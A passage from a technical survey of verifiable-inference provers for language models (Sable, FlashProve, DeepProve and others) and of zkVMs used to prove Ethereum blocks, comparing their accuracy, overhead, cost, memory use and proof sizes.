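Solberg compared Sable's integer model with the original 16-bit floating-point model (BF16) and with versions compressed to 8 bits by two common methods, FP8 and INT8. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a real text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between five equally likely tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

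| Model | Version | Perplexity compared with BF16 | Same greedy token as BF16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | INT8 | +1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| | Sable's integer model | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | BF16 | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | Sable's integer model | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
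| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | Sable's integer model | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

On Qwen2.5-32B, the integer model picks a different greedy token at about one position in seven, but it predicts the actual next token of the text almost as often as the original model (60.4% of the time against 62.0%). Most of the disagreements must therefore be between tokens that were about equally good guesses. The integer model loses 1.4 points on MMLU, while FP8 and INT8 lose at most 0.2. Its 0.6-point loss on GSM8K is only about eight problems out of 1,319, which could be chance.

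The reply itself will usually differ, though. If the two models had an independent 86.3% chance of agreeing at each position, about 5% of 20-token replies would match in full. Agreement is probably higher on text that the model writes itself, but a long reply would still be likely to diverge somewhere.

To find the cause, Solberg made one step at a time more precise. In Qwen2.5-32B, storing queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the perplexity gap. (Queries and keys are the numbers that attention multiplies to decide which earlier tokens matter.) More precise versions of softmax, SiLU and one of the matrix products made almost no difference, and Solberg hasn't found what causes the other 63%. The 12-bit version isn't provable as it stands, because the scores would reach 2^30 and the table of exponentials stops at 2^23. An extra rounding step would fix that, but Solberg estimates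 it would make proofs 30% to 68% slower, depending on the length of the text.

In the Qwen3 models, queries and keys share a fixed amount of precision, and the first version of the conversion split it so badly that keys used only about 2 of their 8 bits in most layers. A better split within the same total removed 53% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B, and raised MMLU scores by 2.6 to 3 points. This suggests that better calibration could recover more of the loss. Queries and keys account for all of the remaining gap in Qwen3-30B-A3B, while the input to the last matrix product of each layer matters most in Qwen3-32B.

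Qwen3-32B also lost 1.7 points on GSM8K, mostly because the integer model opened more of its answers in a chatty step-by-step style, and answers in that style were wrong more often. It did so in 527 of 1,319 answers, compared with 92 for the original model. Small rounding errors had changed how the model approached the problems, which a perplexity score wouldn't reveal.

According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model picks a different greedy token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. It matches its original more closely than any of Sable's three models do, but the two systems use different networks, so these figures are weak evidence of which translation is better. FlashProve also starts from a version of Llama 4 Maverick whose weights someone else had already compressed to 4 bits, which may account for part of the difference. Its developers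 ran no task benchmarks.

### Serving the integer model

*FlashProve-Next* objects that providers don't serve integer models. If the service runs the floating-point network and the proof covers an integer version, the two will sometimes choose different tokens, especially in long replies or when two tokens have nearly the same score. An honest provider then can't prove the reply it sent. The failure also leaks information, because whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden internal values, and a client could learn about them by counting failures over many requests.

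Solberg proposes serving the integer model itself. Sable comes with a serving engine that computes the model exactly, and Solberg compared it with FP8 and BF16 versions of Qwen2.5-32B in SGLang, a widely used serving program. With a single request, Sable's engine generated 27.5 tokens per second, against 25.3 for FP8 and 21.0 for BF16. With 32 requests at once, it generated tokens at 79% of the speed of FP8 and took 2.7 times as long to read the prompts. Counting both reading and generation, it produced 213 tokens per second, compared with 366 for FP8. Some of that gap exists because the FP8 version uses newer, better-tuned kernels.

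So a provider could do this today for an open model, but the model would score a point or two lower on benchmarks, and busy servers would lose about 40% of their throughput. A bank or a hospital that needs proofs might accept that. A company competing to offer the best model probably wouldn't do it for all its customers, but it could offer the integer model as a separate product. It would have to tell customers that the two models may give different answers.

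### Proving floating point within tolerances

*FlashProve-Next* leaves the service as it is. Liang Song, an independent researcher, published it in November 2026. Despite the name, it isn't a new version of Anthropic's system.

The provider first commits to its real weights, number formats and hidden prompts, and to a set of rounding contracts, which limit how far the output of an operation, such as a matrix product, may be from the exact result. The model then runs normally in floating point while the software records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. The provider commits to this record, and a hash then picks random blocks and generated tokens to check, favoring blocks that take more computation. For each chosen block, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within the allowed error. Since every check starts from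 recorded values, rounding errors don't build up across layers.

The tolerances don't seem too tight for honest providers. The tests mentioned earlier, which covered about four million blocks of numbers across five models, produced no false alarms.

But random checks can easily miss a small error, as with the million-step simulation. If half of the blocks are bad, each check has a 50% chance of missing the error, and 105 checks all miss it with probability 2^−105. Even a prover that makes 2^64 attempts has about a 2^−41 chance of passing them all. If only one block in a thousand is bad, the same 105 checks miss it 90% of the time.

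The guarantee therefore applies only above a threshold. By default, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong, measured by compute, on every reply and still pass. It can also replace just under half of the tokens. Song argues that real cost-cutting is cruder. A provider that sends a request to a cheaper model gets every block wrong. Compressing all the matrix products made 68% of the computation wrong by the same measure in one test, or 100% under a rule that also counts errors in the blocks just before. Mixing two models token by token would require keeping both in memory and save less than half of the cost.

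This is reasonable against a provider that wants to save money. It doesn't help against one that wants to change what the reply says, since replacing a single "not" could be enough, and *FlashProve-Next* explicitly excludes small changes of this kind. Sable's proof would catch the changed word, because its integer model allows only one reply for a given prompt and seed. A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because tolerating 10% instead of 50% still leaves plenty of room to change one word. It also takes 2,073 checks instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

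With long prompts, a provider could also cheat by ignoring some of the earlier tokens. Attention gives most of them very little weight, and ignoring the least important ones can change the result by less than ordinary rounding does. With Qwen3-4B and prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, Song estimates that a provider with perfect knowledge of which tokens to ignore could skip 34% to 55% of the computation unnoticed. Recording one more value for each attention step reduces this to between 19% and 37%.

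The system has also proved only small models so far. Its main complete test used Qwen3-0.6B, which is about a fiftieth the size of the models Sable proved. That test had 153 checks, a weaker error bound of 2^−20 and random challenges from an outside source. The test on Qwen3-4B used a development setting with a handful of checks. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Song has proved one type of check on the live model, with the relevant weights made public. The argument that the fastest version of the prover does not reveal secret data is incomplete.

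## Experiments: what it costs to prove a language model's output

Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens of text from Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg puts the prover overhead at about 50, meaning that the proof takes about 50 times as much compute as running the same computation without one. The overhead of the same proof could also be 5 or 200, depending on the baseline.

### One proof, many overheads

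In this test, the prompt made up all but 16 of the 4,096 tokens. Sable's serving engine, which runs the integer model, takes 1.30 seconds to read the prompt and produce the first token, then 37.4 milliseconds for each of the other 15, or 1.86 seconds in total. The overhead is therefore about 50 (92.5 divided by 1.86). Measured against SGLang, which does the same work with the FP8 version of the model in about 1.06 seconds, the overhead is nearly 90. SGLang takes only 0.46 seconds to read 4,096 tokens, so the overhead would be about 200 for a service that mostly reads long documents and gives very short answers.

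Long replies, by contrast, reduce the overhead. A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to fetch all the weights from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. The prover already has the reply, so it can run the whole text through the model in one parallel pass and show that each generated token is the one the model would have produced at that point. Its time therefore depends on the total length of the text and hardly at all on how much of it the model generated. If the model had generated 512 of the 4,096 tokens, Sable's engine would have needed about 20 seconds, and the overhead would have been less than 5.

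But a busy provider generates many replies at once, so each fetch of the weights is used for all of them. With the similar model Qwen3-32B, Sable's engine generates 26.6 tokens per second for one request and a total of 412 for 32 simultaneous requests. At that efficiency, the overhead for the 512-token reply rises back to about 40.

FlashProve, Anthropic's prover, was measured against a demanding baseline, with vLLM, another widely used serving program, running the same model in FP8 on eight H100 GPUs. According to Pogorelec, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as the baseline across all runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. A provider that proved one reply in a hundred would therefore need nearly twice as many GPUs.

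Proving time can also be measured in different ways. DeepProve, a prover from the company Lagrange Labs and several universities, has a reported speed of 64 tokens per minute on a 24-core server. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, repeated the test and got 57.1. The timing starts only after DeepProve has run the integer model and recorded the intermediate values. In their measurements, this first step took 67% of the 1,615 seconds that DeepProve needed for 512 tokens. Including it lowers the speed to 19 tokens per minute.

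Solberg's 92.5 seconds leaves out the commitment to the weights, which a provider makes once per model, and the time to compile Sable's GPU programs, which takes about 24 minutes the first time Sable runs on a new machine. Both omissions are reasonable for a service that runs all day, but someone who wants a single proof would wait much longer.

Proofs also differ in how much of a reply they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof reads a window of 1,024 tokens and checks only one token, the model's top choice after the window. A batch of 24 windows takes 223 seconds, so the system reads about 110 tokens per second but checks only about six and a half per minute. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than whether it was the model's top choice. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the random choices between tokens, and the rule for when to stop.

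### Earlier systems, 2017 to 2025

SafetyNets, published in 2017, used sum-check to verify networks of three or four layers. It replaced the usual activation functions with squaring, which takes one multiplication. In 2021, zkCNN added a sum-check protocol for convolutions, the sliding-window operations in image-recognition networks. By 2024, ZKML could compile models into Halo 2 circuits.

Also in 2024, zkLLM applied these methods to large language models. It proved one pass of LLaMa-2-13B over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on an A100 GPU, after a separate 986-second commitment to the weights. The proofs were smaller than 200 kilobytes.

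Xia and colleagues couldn't match this speed with the public code. One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 47.8 seconds, or about 25.5 minutes for all 32 layers. That is nearly twice the published time for a model almost twice as large. The code had changed since the paper, and their GPU was a slower version of the A100. More seriously, they noticed that the refactored code still accepts the proof after someone changes the weights, so the proof doesn't show which model produced the output.

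In 2025 Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, proved an output of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. They didn't state the number of tokens, but Xia and colleagues infer from the matrix sizes that it was 32. DeepProve's developers describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, and zkLLM as a system for particular components such as softmax.

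### Systems from 2026

In this table, "tokens per second" counts all the tokens that the prover processes, including the prompt.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Overhead | Proof size | Time to verify | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 (0.27 billion parameters) | CPU server | 1.4 | 24 to about 1,000, depending on the test | 13–18 MB | 1–3.7 s | Whole reply, with zero knowledge |
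| Attestable (alpha) | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 53 | – | 4.4–7.9 MiB | – | One sequence of 16K tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion, about 16 billion used per token) | One H100 | 110 | 72 to 94, against vLLM | 18.8 MB | 17 s on 24 threads | One token after 1,024, with zero knowledge |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 50 against its own engine, about 90 against SGLang | 134.8 MiB | 19 s on one core | Whole reply, 4,096 tokens in total, no zero knowledge |
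| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 41 | 41 against its own engine | 345.7 MiB | 40 s on one core | Whole reply, 16,384 tokens in total, no zero knowledge |

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) was the first to prove complete replies. Like Sable, it checks the finished text in one pass. Following the model as it writes would require either covering the growing text again for every new token or modelling the computer's memory inside the circuit, and both take a lot of computation. DeepProve combines sum-check and lookup arguments with a pairing-based commitment. It proves 174 tokens per minute on GPT-2, about twice its speed on Gemma 3. Dividing the work among several machines raises the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

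Both models are tiny by 2026 standards. Per parameter and token, DeepProve takes thousands of times longer than Sable, though much of this gap is because DeepProve ran on ordinary processors instead of a GPU. When Xia and colleagues tried DeepProve on a 7-billion-parameter model, it failed in every configuration.

FlashProve handles a far larger model, with 400 billion parameters. Like Sable, it proves an integer model with lookup tables and a hash-based commitment, but it hides the weights and uses a 64-bit field. It sends the weights through the GPU a few at a time, so one 80 GB GPU is enough. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, probably because each proof uses up some of the random padding that hides the weights. A client downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once, plus one proof per request.

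An earlier open-source system, VerInf, also proved output from Llama 4 Maverick. Proving 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, according to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). The proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check on 20 processor cores, longer than it took to make. FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller. Its GPU time averages about nine seconds per request when 24 requests share a batch, but it runs on a much more powerful machine.

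Sable first makes a forward pass through the model, committing to each layer's intermediate values and then deleting them. It keeps only the values passed from one layer to the next. It then works backwards from the reply to the prompt, as GKR does, recomputing each layer's values when needed. A shorter final pass recomputes them to open the commitments at the places the verifier checks.

At a rental price of $2.50 per hour for the GPU, the 92.5-second proof costs 6.4 cents, while running the integer model costs about 0.13 cents. Proving four sequences of 4,096 tokens together lowers the cost to 4.4 cents each. A proof for one sequence of 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents. A prompt of random tokens takes as long to prove as a real one, so the cost doesn't depend on the content of the text. Random sampling adds only 304 lookups to more than 100 billion.

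The figures for Attestable deserve less confidence. They come from the company's own blog, which labels them as alpha results. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* noted that, as of 12 August, nobody outside the company could rerun the benchmarks, and that the company hadn't said which proof system it uses, so nobody could review its soundness. The speed is plausible, since Sable, whose code is public, proves a similar-sized model at 41 tokens per second for the same length of text. But Attestable's proofs are more than 40 times smaller than Sable's, and without a description of the system, we can't know what the company gave up to make them that small.

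*NanoZK* also reports proofs of only 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes for each half of a layer, whatever the layer's width. But it has complete measurements only for layers up to 128 numbers wide, and GPT-2's layers are 768 wide. The figure of about two minutes on 12 GPUs for GPT-2 is a projection. On an ordinary processor, running many proofs in parallel made the system only 2.66 times faster.

### Where the time goes

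For each token, Qwen2.5-32B does about 32 billion multiplications in matrix products, which sum-check proves efficiently. In the 4,096-token proof, each token also needs about 20 million committed values and 26 million lookups for rounding, range checks and functions such as softmax. Each of these counts is less than a thousandth of the number of multiplications, but together the committed values and lookups take more of the prover's time.

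In Solberg's measurements of a single layer, the forward pass takes 0.26 seconds, the backward pass 1.01 and the final pass 0.30. The parts of the backward pass that take the longest are preparing the data, the feed-forward step with its activation function, softmax, and combining claims about the committed values, none of which is a matrix product.

Attention accounts for a larger share of the work as the text gets longer, because the model compares each token with all the tokens before it. A text of 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million pairs to compare, and one of 16,384 has 134 million. Qwen2.5-32B makes each comparison 40 times per layer, and softmax takes the exponential of every result. For the longer text, these exponentials require about 5.4 billion lookups in each of the 64 layers, and together they account for roughly half of all the lookups in the proof.

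The effect is clear when the total number of tokens stays the same. Four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens take 253.1 seconds to prove together, while one sequence of 16,384 takes 397.5. The three timings for this model fit a simple formula:

- about 39 seconds whatever the length;
- about 41 seconds for every 4,096 tokens;
- about 12 seconds for attention at 4,096 tokens, growing with the square of the length.

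By this formula, attention takes 13% of the proving time at 4,096 tokens and 48% at 16,384. Proving a text of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel, would take 3.8 hours, and a million tokens would take about nine days. Three timings are weak evidence for a formula with three unknowns, and Sable can't run proofs for texts this long. Longer texts also take more time to run without a proof, so the overhead doesn't necessarily rise with length, and in Solberg's tests it fell from 50 to 41.

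Part of the fixed work is proving that the weights used match the commitment, which takes the same amount of work for a short text as for a long one. In a related system that proves fine-tuning, Xia and colleagues found that this step took about 11.5 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model and varied by less than 1% between 64 and 2,048 tokens.

This affects mixture-of-experts models most. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token, so it should need about a tenth of the arithmetic of Qwen3-32B. But Sable takes 84.7 seconds to prove its computation on 4,096 tokens, compared with 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B, because neither attention nor the commitment to all the weights shrinks in proportion. The overhead of 17 that Solberg reports for this model is low because Sable's engine runs it slowly, at a fifth of the speed of Qwen3-32B. Compared with reading the prompt alone,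 the overhead is 41.

Proving four sequences of Qwen3-30B-A3B together takes only 2.15 times as long as proving one, because they share the fixed work. FlashProve spreads the work on 400 billion weights over 24 requests, which probably explains much of its speed.

Other provers spend their time differently. When Xia and colleagues compared six of them, they found that no single step was always the most expensive:

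- In zkLLM, opening commitments took the largest share at 1,024 tokens (36%). At 2,048 tokens, computing the intermediate values overtook it, with 44%.
- In DeepProve running on a GPU, commitments and openings together took between about a quarter and a third. Most of the rest was sum-check and lookups, which its timers can't separate.
- In Expander, a GKR prover that they tested on one block of a language model, sum-check took 80% to 85%.
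- In ZKTorch, which doesn't use sum-check, commitments took 56%.

Switching to a hash-based commitment in Expander reduced the proving time for the same block by about a third and the verification time by about 60%, but made the proof seven times larger. The two versions used different fields, which may account for some of the difference.

### What made provers faster

Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token. One reason is its GPU, which has 3.5 times as many cores as an A100 and runs them at a higher clock speed. Another is its 31-bit field. On a GPU, multiplying two numbers in zkLLM's 255-bit field takes about 64 small multiplications before the reduction modulo the prime, while Sable's field takes only one. Sable's random challenges come from a larger field, so only part of the work gets the full speedup.

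Much of the remaining speedup came from keeping the GPU busy. Sum-check has many short rounds, and early versions of Sable went back to the CPU in each round to calculate the next challenge. Solberg moved the hashing onto the GPU and removed other delays, which cut the time for an eight-layer test from about 23 seconds to 16. He then recorded the GPU's instructions for one layer and replayed them for the others, which cut the time for a full 4,096-token proof from 133 seconds to 106. At 16,384 tokens, replaying saved only 1% because the longer rounds already kept the GPU busy.

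Combining the claims about each layer earlier in the protocol let the prover recompute every layer once in its final passes instead of three times. This saved a further 8% at 4,096 tokens and 12.5% at 16,384.

These gains are hard to predict. Solberg tried several other optimisations that made no difference or slowed the prover down. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that should have helped, but the proving time for one layer fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Keeping the program running between steps saved 2.3 seconds, and keeping data on the GPU instead of writing it to disk saved 1.3. But a method for elliptic-curve arithmetic that was meant to be faster added 1.3 seconds, and a new way of computing the intermediate values added 2.2.

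### Memory, context length and proof size

The intermediate values for a 16,384-token Sable proof take up several terabytes, but the GPU has 96 GB of memory, so Sable handles one layer at a time and recomputes values instead of storing them. Recomputing a layer takes 42 milliseconds at 4,096 tokens, so recomputing all 64 layers takes under three seconds.

Proving even a single layer can require more memory than the GPU has. The prover uses 72 GiB of GPU memory at 16,384 tokens and runs out at 32,768 tokens, or with eight sequences of 4,096. FlashProve's published tests stop at 1,024 tokens. Many chatbots accept far longer prompts, so these systems can't yet prove the outputs for some of the requests they handle every day. Splitting a layer into smaller pieces might avoid the memory limit, but the time for attention would still grow with the square of the sequence length.

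Proving also takes a lot of main memory. DeepProve needed 60 GB for 64 tokens of its 0.27-billion-parameter model and 260 GB for 1,024 tokens. FlashProve needs about as much memory as the longer run (260 GB according to Solberg, 290 GB according to Pogorelec) for a model more than a thousand times larger, so good memory management makes a big difference. Xia and colleagues found that moving data took at most 8% of the proving time in the cases they could measure. Provers usually run out of memory before slow memory becomes a serious problem.

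Sable's main weakness is the size of its proofs. Its shortest test covers 4,096 tokens, which is roughly 16 kilobytes of text, and the proof is nearly 9,000 times larger. Downloading the proof takes about 11 seconds at 100 megabits per second, compared with 1.5 seconds for FlashProve's. An early version of Sable produced proofs of 360 MiB, and Solberg reduced this mainly by packing the committed values into fewer, wider tables that share Merkle trees.

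Recursion could make the proofs much smaller. Solberg estimates that the first layer would add about 10% to the proving time. So far he has built only the part that proves the verifier's hashes, which would take about 5.5 seconds.

Verification takes longer than running the model on a GPU, but it doesn't need a GPU or the weights. Without a proof, a verifier would have to rerun the model, which for Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens would take about 45 minutes on a single processor core doing 100 billion operations per second. Sable's verifier takes 19 seconds on one core. FlashProve's takes 21 seconds on one thread and 17 seconds on 24 threads, so most of its work evidently can't run in parallel.

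### Will the overhead keep falling?

Proving has become much faster since zkLLM, but so has running the models, and the overhead is the ratio of the two times. A 13-billion-parameter model needs about 53 trillion operations to read 2,048 tokens, which an A100 can do in roughly 0.4 seconds. zkLLM's proving time of 803 seconds is about 2,000 times as long. The comparable overhead for Sable is the factor of 200 given at the beginning of this section, for reading a prompt with SGLang. The overhead therefore fell by a factor of only about ten, while the proving time per parameter and token fell by a factor of more than 40. Unlike Sable, zkLLM also hides the weights.

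Xia and colleagues report a much lower overhead for zkLLM, 249 to 341 times for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. But this implies that the layer took 0.19 seconds to run without a proof at 2,048 tokens, about as long as an A100 needs for all 32 layers. If their baseline was the time to run the whole model, the real overhead of the code they tested was at least 8,000 times.

Before writing Sable's prover, Solberg estimated its speed by counting all the operations and dividing by the rate at which the GPU can perform them. The central estimate was 37.7 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 254 seconds for 16,384. The real prover takes 2.45 and 1.56 times as long. Matching that estimate with the current design would reduce the overhead at 4,096 tokens from a factor of 50 to about 20, or from nearly 90 to about 36 against SGLang. The largest rounds of the prover's lookup argument already use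 83% to 88% of the GPU's memory bandwidth, so they have little room to get faster. Another tenfold reduction would probably require a protocol with far fewer committed values and lookups, or different hardware.

Xia and colleagues list 20 hardware designs for speeding up proofs, some of which make a single step over a thousand times faster. Only three report any test on a neural network, and all three used convolutional networks for images. Speeding up one step also does little to shorten the whole proof if the other steps take as long as before. Chimera, a GPU design, made sum-check eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because commitments then took most of the time.

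Provers may be able to get more speed from GPUs. Most of a GPU's computing power for AI is in units that multiply matrices of small numbers, and until recently provers barely used these units for the proof itself. TensorZKP, a system that rewrites sum-check and the encoding step as matrix products, runs 36 times faster than an ordinary GPU prover, its developers report, though they didn't test it on a neural network. If a quarter of that gain carried over to a prover like Sable, the overhead would fall to between 5 and 10.

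Faster inference can increase the overhead of proving relative to inference. When a provider switches to a lower-precision number format or skips part of the computation, the model runs faster, but proving speeds up only if the proof system can take advantage of the same change. The overhead may therefore rise even if each proof costs the provider less every year.

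## Experiments and practice: proving ordinary programs

Most software has no large matrix products for a prover to exploit. To prove a run of an ordinary program, such as a simulation or a bank's interest calculation, developers usually use a zkVM. As of late 2026, a zkVM on a laptop can prove about ten million instructions per second, while a processor core executes billions.

### How a zkVM proves a run

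The circuit in a zkVM describes a whole processor. According to *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026), the processor usually implements a variant of RISC-V, a free and fairly simple instruction set. The user writes a program in an ordinary language such as Rust, and a compiler turns it into RISC-V instructions. The proof covers only those instructions, so a compiler error can lead to a valid proof about the wrong program.

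The prover runs the program and records a table with one row per instruction. Each row contains the instruction, its position in the program, the numbers it read and the number it wrote. A lookup argument confirms that each instruction is in the program at that position, and equations check that the row follows the processor's rules.

For example, an 8-bit processor adds 200 and 100 and gets 44, because it drops the carry when a result exceeds 255. The prover supplies the carry c, and the equation 200 + 100 = 44 + 256c holds with c = 1. Range checks make sure that the result fits in 8 bits and that c is 0 or 1.

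Other instructions work on individual bits. The AND of 12 and 10 is 8, because 1100 and 1010 share a 1 only in the first place. A lookup table for the AND of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 rows, but one for 64-bit numbers would need 2^128. *Jolt*, by Arun, Setty and Thaler, describes a zkVM that uses such tables without anyone writing them down. The multilinear extension of the AND table has a short formula, which multiplies each pair of matching bits and adds up the products with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The verifier can therefore evaluate it at a random point with about 128 multiplications.

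The proof must also show that every read from memory returns what the program last wrote there. Suppose a program does the following:

1. write 5 to cell A
2. write 9 to cell B
3. read A and get 5
4. write 6 to A
5. read A and get 6.

The prover can sort these rows by cell and then by time. The values for A are now 5, 5, 6 and 6, and each read is correct if it matches the row above. If the prover had returned the old 5 in the last step, that 5 would come directly after a 6. To check that the prover didn't change any rows while sorting, the verifier uses random weights to turn each row into a single number. It then picks a random Z and compares the product of (Z − row) over all rows in each list. Reordering a list doesn't change its product, but changing a row almost always does. Some newer systems, including the zkVM from Nexus, use a lookup argument for this check.

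A long run produces billions of rows. Most zkVMs split the table into pieces, prove the pieces in parallel and merge the proofs by recursion. Each proof includes the processor's state at the start and end of its piece, so the merging step can check that each piece starts in the state where the previous one ended.

### Speeds and overhead

Developers measure proving speed in cycles per second, where one cycle is roughly one instruction. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* reports that Lattice Jolt, the newest version of Jolt, proves over 2 million cycles per second on a MacBook's processor and over 10 million on its GPU. Its commitments rely on lattice problems, which cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers. Its proofs are under 100 kilobytes, compared with 200 to 600 kilobytes or more for other zkVMs that resist quantum attacks.

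BlockEden.xyz's *ZKsync Airbender zkVM* (2026) gives somewhat older figures for an H100 GPU: 21.8 million cycles per second for Airbender, 3.45 million for SP1 Turbo and 1.1 million for RISC Zero. SP1 has the most open-source projects in production, according to *Proving the Wrong Program*. SP1 Hypercube, the newer version, needs roughly half as many GPUs as SP1 Turbo for the same work.

A laptop core that runs at 4 GHz and executes one instruction per tick gets through 4 billion instructions per second. Lattice Jolt proves 10 million per second with the GPU and 2 million with the processor alone, so its overhead is 400x with the GPU and 2,000x without it. But modern cores often execute several instructions per tick, and at five per tick the overheads rise to 2,000x and 10,000x. These calculations probably understate the extra work, because they compare a prover that uses the whole chip with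 a program that uses one core. a16z crypto gives an overhead of "roughly 10,000x" without saying what it compares, and adds that the figure was in the millions four years ago.

This is far more than the overhead of 50 to 90 for Sable's proofs of language models, because a zkVM has to check each instruction separately. Using memory adds especially high overhead. RISC-V has only 32 registers, so compiled programs keep moving numbers between registers and memory. A chip does this quickly, but a zkVM has to prove every transfer. Alt reports in *Faster zkVM proofs via WebAssembly and crush* that compiling programs to avoid many of these transfers made proofs of one Ethereum block 1.45 times faster.

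The million-step simulation with about a million numbers in its state needs at least 10^12 instructions. A 4 GHz core could run it in a little over four minutes. Lattice Jolt would take about 28 hours to prove the run on a MacBook's GPU, if the MacBook had enough memory. At the current 200 bytes per cycle, proving it would need 200 terabytes, so the prover would have to split the run into many pieces.

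### Proving Ethereum blocks

The largest practical use of zkVMs is in blockchains. Ethereum is a public record of payments and program runs that thousands of independent computers maintain together. Every 12 seconds, one of them proposes a new block of transactions, and the others rerun them to check the result, so the slower computers limit how much the network can process. With a proof, each computer could check a block in milliseconds, even if it were as cheap as a Raspberry Pi, as *Scaling the L1 to Gigagas with Real-Time Proving* points out.

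Separate blockchains called rollups already depend on such proofs. A rollup runs transactions on its own machines and posts the results to Ethereum with a proof. Several rollups use Airbender, and its developer, ZKsync, says proving a transfer costs $0.0001.

Proving Ethereum's own blocks is harder because the proof has to be ready almost immediately. In July the Ethereum Foundation (2025) set a target of 10 seconds for 99% of blocks, since a block takes about 1.5 of the 12 seconds to spread across the network. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube* had described a cluster of about 160 GPUs, costing $300,000 to $400,000, that could prove over 90% of blocks in time. The hardware requirements have since fallen quickly. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reported a tenfold reduction, Sun (2026), in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*, a further fourfold one, and EconoTimes'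 *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026) a test with a single GPU:

| System | GPUs | Blocks tested | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP1 Hypercube, 2025 | 16 RTX 5090 | 954 | 95.4% under 10 s, 99.7% under 12 s |
| OpenVM 2.1 Preview, July 2026 | 4 RTX 5090 | 7,200 | 5.0 s on average, 99% within 9.7 s |
| OpenVM 2.1 Preview, July 2026 | 16 RTX 5090 | 7,200 | 2.4 s on average, 99% within 3.7 s |
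| Airbender Prime, October 2026 | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 7,200 | 99% within 10 s, all under 12 s |

Airbender Prime ran on the same type of GPU as Sable. That GPU rents for about $2.50 per hour, or $60 per day, and Ethereum produces 7,200 blocks a day, so each proof costs about 0.8 cents.

OpenVM's proofs have 100 bits of proven security, below the Ethereum Foundation's long-term target of 128. According to a16z crypto, hash-based systems have difficulty reaching 128 bits because their error grows in proportion to the number of steps. With a field of 2^128 elements, a run of a billion steps (about 2^30) has an error of about 2^30/2^128, or 2^−98. Lattice Jolt targets 128 bits, and its error grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

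a16z crypto also objects that many hash-based systems use special hash functions that are easy to prove but that cryptographers have studied much less than the standard ones. The company develops Jolt, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the Ethereum Foundation is also moving away from these functions.

Tests on ordinary blocks don't show how long the hardest blocks would take to prove. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum hitting real-time zk-proof milestone is ‘ZK man on the moon moment’* reports that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin raised this problem about the 160-GPU cluster. Transaction fees reflect the work of running an operation, not of proving it, so an attacker could fill a block with operations that are quick to run but slow to prove. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) constructs nine attack scenarios against rollups, several based on such operations.

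Provers also have little time. CryptoSlate reports that Ethereum's original schedule leaves one or two seconds to prove a block, and that an upgrade called Glamsterdam would extend this to between six and nine. OpenVM could meet that limit for 99% of today's blocks with 16 GPUs, but not with four. The upgrade also targets 3.3 times as much computation per block, so proving may require more than 16 GPUs.

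Ethereum doesn't yet rely on proofs of its own blocks. In October 2026 an Ethereum Foundation engineer, Tau Lepton, tested OpenVM on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) reports that the trial had produced more than 36,000 proofs, using eight GPUs for each of two versions of the Ethereum software. Lepton advised validators, the computers that vote on blocks, to keep running the transactions themselves. In Buterin's roadmap, the move to recursive proofs comes after an upgrade planned for 2027, according to The Block's *'It's really not just a blockchain anymore'* (2026).

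### Counting with decision diagrams

A zkVM can prove that a program counted the solutions of a formula, but a protocol designed for counting can have much lower overhead. The textbook sum-check prover is far too slow for large formulas because it computes huge sums, which practical counting programs avoid when a formula has enough structure. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) added a protocol similar to sum-check to such a program.

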